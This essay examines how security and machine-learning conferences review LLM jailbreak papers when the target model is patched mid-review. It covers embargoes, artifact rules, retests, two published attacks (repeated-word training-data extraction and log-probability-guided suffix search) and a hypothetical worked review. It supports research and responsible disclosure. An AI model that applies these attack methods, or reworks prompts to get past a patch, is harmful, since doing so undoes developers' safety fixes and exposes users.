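The security conferences ask for more discussion of who might be harmed. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), USENIX Security required every 2026 submission to analyse its ethics from the point of view of everyone it affects. For a jailbreak, this would include the model's users, possible victims and companies whose models have the same weakness. USENIX Security has made the analysis optional for 2027, though reviewers can still ask for it. ACM CCS kept the requirement for research on real-world vulnerabilities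 and pointed authors to the 2026 USENIX policy for guidance.

A developer's patch may help a paper at TMLR, a machine-learning journal. Under its ethics guidelines, a paper presenting a new attack would be expected to offer defences or other ways to reduce the harm. Authors can describe and test the patch if the developer has told them how it stops the attack, but they have less to offer if nobody knows why the attack stopped working.

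### What reviewers can check

USENIX Security and ACM CCS require an "Open Science" appendix, which lists the code, data and other material that reviewers need to evaluate the paper. Authors can withhold material if they explain why. ACM CCS accepts responsible disclosure and the danger of releasing an attack too early as reasons. USENIX Security accepts adversarial risk, but asks authors to show the material to reviewers in confidence if possible.

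Authors who attack a hosted model can share their prompts, the responses and the judge's verdicts, but not the model. Reviewers can use this material to decide whether the responses were harmful and whether the authors counted them correctly. They cannot repeat the experiment after a patch, however much the authors share.

The three security conferences also stop authors from changing shared material after a deadline. IEEE S&P freezes it when the paper is due, and the other two allow three more days. If the developer patches the model later, the frozen files show that the team had the responses before the patch, but not that the named model produced them. The developer could check that against its own logs, if it still has them and wants to help.

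Who will eventually see the files submitted with a dangerous jailbreak depends on the conference. ICML publishes the original manuscript and supplementary material of every accepted paper, so any prompts a team includes for reviewers become public if the paper is accepted. At ICLR, authors can instead post a link to their code in a comment visible only to the reviewers and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing.

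Reviewers may not be allowed to try an unpublished attack on a commercial model. ACM CCS forbids them to give any part of a submission to a public AI service. The rule is meant to keep confidential papers out of chatbots that reviewers use for help with their reviews. But a reviewer who pastes an unpublished jailbreak into ChatGPT is also giving OpenAI part of the submission, and may alert the company before the authors have reported the attack. NeurIPS has a similar rule against sharing submissions or their code with AI models it hasn't approved.

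Reviewers can test an attack without sending prompts to an outside company by running an open-weight model on their own computer, although the NeurIPS wording leaves some doubt about whether even that is allowed. For a hosted model, the safest course is to ask the authors to run the test. Conferences could help by stating whether reviewers may rerun attacks, and on which systems.

### Adding a retest to a paper under review

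ICLR gives authors the most freedom to revise their papers. For the 2027 conference, they could upload revisions from 29 October to 11 November 2026, with an extra page for new results and discussion. Software marks the changes from the original, so reviewers can find a retest quickly. Reviewers may ignore changes that go far beyond the original paper, but a dated table of old and new success rates would probably not go that far.

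ICLR's openness makes an embargo harder to keep. Suppose a team reported its attack on 16 September, the day papers were due, and agreed to keep it secret for 90 days, until 15 December. ICLR opened its discussions to public comment on 29 October and is due to release all submissions and reviews after its decisions on 9 December. Withdrawing the paper wouldn't keep it secret, because ICLR leaves withdrawn papers public. The team would have to report the attack earlier or leave the sensitive details out of the submission.

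IEEE S&P assigns each paper that reaches the second round one of two forms of reply. Depending on the form, authors may include either no new material or only what the reviewers asked for. Breaking either rule means immediate rejection. A team that volunteers a retest after the developer patches the model can therefore have its paper rejected, so a reviewer who wants to know the current success rate has to ask for it.

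IEEE S&P prints a public summary of the reviews, of up to 500 words, in each accepted paper. The summary gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any remaining concerns, and the authors can reply at similar length. The summary would be a good place to record that a target has changed, for example that the developer patched the attack in June and that reviewers accepted the paper on the evidence from March.

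ACM CCS reviewers can ask for a minor revision, which may include small experiments. In the second review cycle of 2026, authors had 51 days between the decision and the deadline for approval of these revisions, which is enough time to retest saved prompts or try the method on an open-weight model. USENIX Security allows only 12 days in its first 2027 cycle, mainly for clarifications and a fuller discussion of limitations. Authors there could say when they tested their attacks but would have little time for a new experiment.

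USENIX Security can also delay an accepted paper to protect users. Authors in the first cycle submit their final papers by 14 January 2027, and the conference then puts them online. If the authors request an embargo, the conference waits until the symposium opens on 11 August. This gives the developer almost seven more months to fix the problem, but it also means the reported success rate is more out of date when the paper appears.

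### Two attack papers at ICLR

ICLR 2025 accepted the repeated-word paper even though OpenAI had blocked the published attack more than a year before the conference, so a patch doesn't rule out acceptance. But the 2023 preprint, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, presented only one new attack on ChatGPT in its abstract. For the ICLR version, Nasr and colleagues added the fine-tuning attack, which a filter on repeated words couldn't stop. ICLR's decision therefore doesn't show whether the repeated-word attack would have been enough by itself.

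The repeated-word results are also easier to verify after a patch than most jailbreak results, because a reviewer can still check the saved responses against the public text they matched.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) relied less on hosted models by attacking many that anyone can download. Their paper, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a prompt template with a random search for a suffix, guided by the model's word probabilities. In the version that ICLR accepted, they report a 100% success rate on 12 models, as judged by GPT-4. Ten are open-weight models, including one trained specifically to resist the 2023 suffix attack, and the other two are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

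If OpenAI stopped providing word probabilities, the search would have nothing to guide it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Researchers could still run it on the other ten models to check whether the method works as described. They might have to replace GPT-4 as the judge, since it is also a hosted model. If they had the original responses, they could score those with the new judge too and see how much of any difference in results came from changing the judge.

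The paper's targets include GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't release until May 2024, so the team evidently kept adding targets after first posting the paper on 2 April. A team can use a result on a newer model to answer the complaint that its paper covers only outdated systems. That result doesn't show whether the developer has patched the older models, so a team with access to both should report the two sets of results separately.

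The reported success rate also changed between versions. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported nearly 100% at a 2024 ICML workshop and 100% in the ICLR abstract. The difference is small, but anyone who compares a retest with the published rate should say which version they used.

Both security conferences that give specific advice on machine-learning papers would look closely at how widely such attacks work. USENIX Security lists jailbreaks among the attacks it invites papers on, and asks authors to explain how general and practical their attack is. ACM CCS also wants evidence, such as results showing that an attack works on several families of models. It rules out papers that only collect examples or "trial-and-error probes".

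These requirements make papers more likely to survive a patch, because an attack that works on several families of models can usually be shown on an open-weight one. They resemble the standard in Rando's essay, under which a small variation on a known jailbreak is not enough. But a reviewer who applied them rigidly could reject a paper about a serious flaw in one very popular product. The repeated-word attack is a borderline case, since it caused large leaks only on GPT-3.5, which millions of people were using at the time.

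Two accepted papers can't show how often reviewers mark a paper down because its attack has been patched. The cases where a patch mattered most are probably among the rejected papers. NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and ICML publishes reviews only of accepted papers. ICLR's archive is the best place to look because it includes rejected and withdrawn submissions. A researcher could collect every submission that attacks a hosted model, note whether the target changed during review and whether a reviewer mentioned it, and compare the decisions. The comparison would need to control for paper quality, because reviewers of a weak paper may complain about an outdated model along with many other problems.

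### Whether to require a retest

A retest shows whether the attack is still a danger. It can also narrow the date of the patch, which developers often don't announce. If the team has saved its prompts and settings, rerunning them on the same requests takes far less work than finding the attack did. Sometimes the retest shows that the developer hasn't patched anything, which gives the authors a strong reason to contact the company again and to leave the prompts out of the final paper.

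If reviewers also want new variants of the attack, the work grows quickly, because developing them may take longer than the original study. Further testing may be impossible if the developer has closed the team's account or retired the model. Researchers at a large company can afford repeated tests more easily than a graduate student.

Retest results also go out of date, since the developer may change the system again between a retest in July and the conference in December. If every reviewer could ask for the latest figure, authors would keep rerunning the experiment and the paper would still be out of date when it appeared.

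The more serious objection to retesting attacks during review is that it can penalise authors for reporting early. Suppose two teams find different but equally effective jailbreaks of the same model in May. One tells the developer immediately, and by July its jailbreak's success rate has fallen from 80% to 4%. The other says nothing until the reviews arrive, so its jailbreak still works 80% of the time in July. A reviewer who prefers the higher current rate will reward the team that left users exposed for two extra months, and other researchers will wait longer to report their own attacks.

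A reviewer who insists that an attack must still work is in effect asking for a paper about an unpatched product. Authors may respond by changing the prompt until it gets past the patch, then publishing a working attack soon after the patch had made users safer.

These objections apply mainly to making acceptance depend on the retest. Conferences could avoid most of them by asking for one retest of the saved prompts, on a stated date before the final version, and telling reviewers not to lower their scores if the attack's success rate has fallen. Authors who can't do the retest would explain why. Authors would have to find a new variant only if their paper claims that the weakness survived the patch.

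A cut-off date would also keep reviewers from repeatedly asking for tests on newer models. NeurIPS already has one for competing papers. Work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 counts as contemporaneous with submissions due in May, so reviewers shouldn't reject a paper because of a comparison with it. Authors are still expected to make the comparison where feasible. A conference could treat model updates the same way, judging a paper on the versions available at the cut-off while encouraging authors to add later results.

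Retests by other teams are also useful, but researchers have few obvious places to publish them. USENIX Security has stopped taking replication papers for 2027. NeurIPS has a reproducibility track for selected papers that TMLR has accepted, and its main track accepts papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. A paper that only reports that an old prompt has stopped working would contribute too little for either NeurIPS track. If researchers also tested new variants and open-weight models, they could explain what the patch did, which would be a contribution even if every attack failed.

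### A worked review

In a hypothetical paper, a team tests a jailbreak of a commercial chat model. From 2 to 6 March, it sends the model 200 harmful requests, each once with and once without the jailbreak. It reports the attack to the developer on 9 March. On 15 June, it repeats the test with the same requests, settings and judge.

| Test | Successes with the jailbreak | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
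| 2 to 6 March | 160 of 200 (80%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| 15 June | 8 of 200 (4%) | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |

The reviewer first checks whether chance could explain the drop. With 200 requests, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 85% for the March result and from about 2% to 8% for the June result. The intervals are so far apart that something must have changed. In June the jailbreak did no better than a plain request, so it had probably stopped helping. The reviewer also asks someone to read the eight remaining successes, since a judge that wrongly marks 4% of failed responses as successes would produce about that many even if every response had failed.

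The right-hand column helps explain the drop. The success rate for plain requests hardly changed, which suggests that the developer blocked this jailbreak specifically. If the model had become much more cautious in general, plain requests would probably have failed more often too. The evidence is limited because plain requests succeeded so rarely in March that their success rate had little room to fall. Borderline requests, which the model answered about half the time in March, would have been a better test of general caution.

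The paper makes six claims, and the patch affects them differently.

| Claim in the paper | The reviewer's assessment |
|---|---|
| The jailbreak worked on 160 of 200 requests in early March | Survives the patch if the saved responses support the count |
| The jailbreak succeeds on 80% of requests to this model | Needs the test dates, the model version and the past tense |
| The developer stopped the attack between 9 March and 15 June | Likely, but the authors should call it an inference unless the developer confirms it |
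| The jailbreak is more effective than an older one | Needs a new comparison on an open-weight model |
| All chat models have the same weakness | Needs tests on several open-weight models |
| The patch removed the weakness | Needs new variants, tested on the patched system |

The authors compare their attack with an older jailbreak, whose 55% success rate they took from another team's paper. That team used different requests and tested the model the previous autumn. In early March the authors could have run both attacks on the same unpatched model, but the developer has since patched it. A comparison on the patched model would show only which attack the developer had blocked more thoroughly. The reviewer asks them to run both on an open-weight model, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. This will show which attack is stronger on that model, and the authors shouldn't claim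 more than that.

To check the claim about all chat models, the reviewer asks for tests on three open-weight models from different developers. Suppose the jailbreak works on 65% of requests to the first, 45% to the second and 3% to the third, while plain requests rarely work on any of them. These results would show that the weakness is not confined to one company, but that the claim about "all chat models" is wrong. The authors can report that the jailbreak worked on two of three open-weight models, and anyone can repeat those tests.

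If the jailbreak failed on all three, the March result would still be valid, but the paper would report a flaw in only one product, which a reviewer at ACM CCS might consider too narrow. A reviewer who cared mainly about users' safety might still want to accept it, especially if many people used the product and the answers were dangerous.

The authors never tested the claim that the patch removed the weakness. Their results don't settle it, because the eight successes may be the judge's mistakes and a filter that blocked only the exact wording could have caused the 192 failures. The simplest solution is to delete the claim. If the authors want to keep it, they need to develop new attacks of the same kind and report how much effort they spent.

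The reviewer recommends acceptance if the authors add the open-weight tests and narrow their claims, and tells the committee that the 4% did not lower the paper's score. The reviewer also asks for both rates and their dates in the abstract. The JailbreakBench team put its retest in an appendix, but many readers won't get that far, and several of these conferences don't require reviewers to read appendices.

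The recommendation would be different if the authors hadn't saved the commercial model's responses from March. The reviewer would have only their word for the 80%, and no new test could confirm it. The open-weight results alone would have to justify publication, with the March figure mentioned as an observation that nobody can now check.
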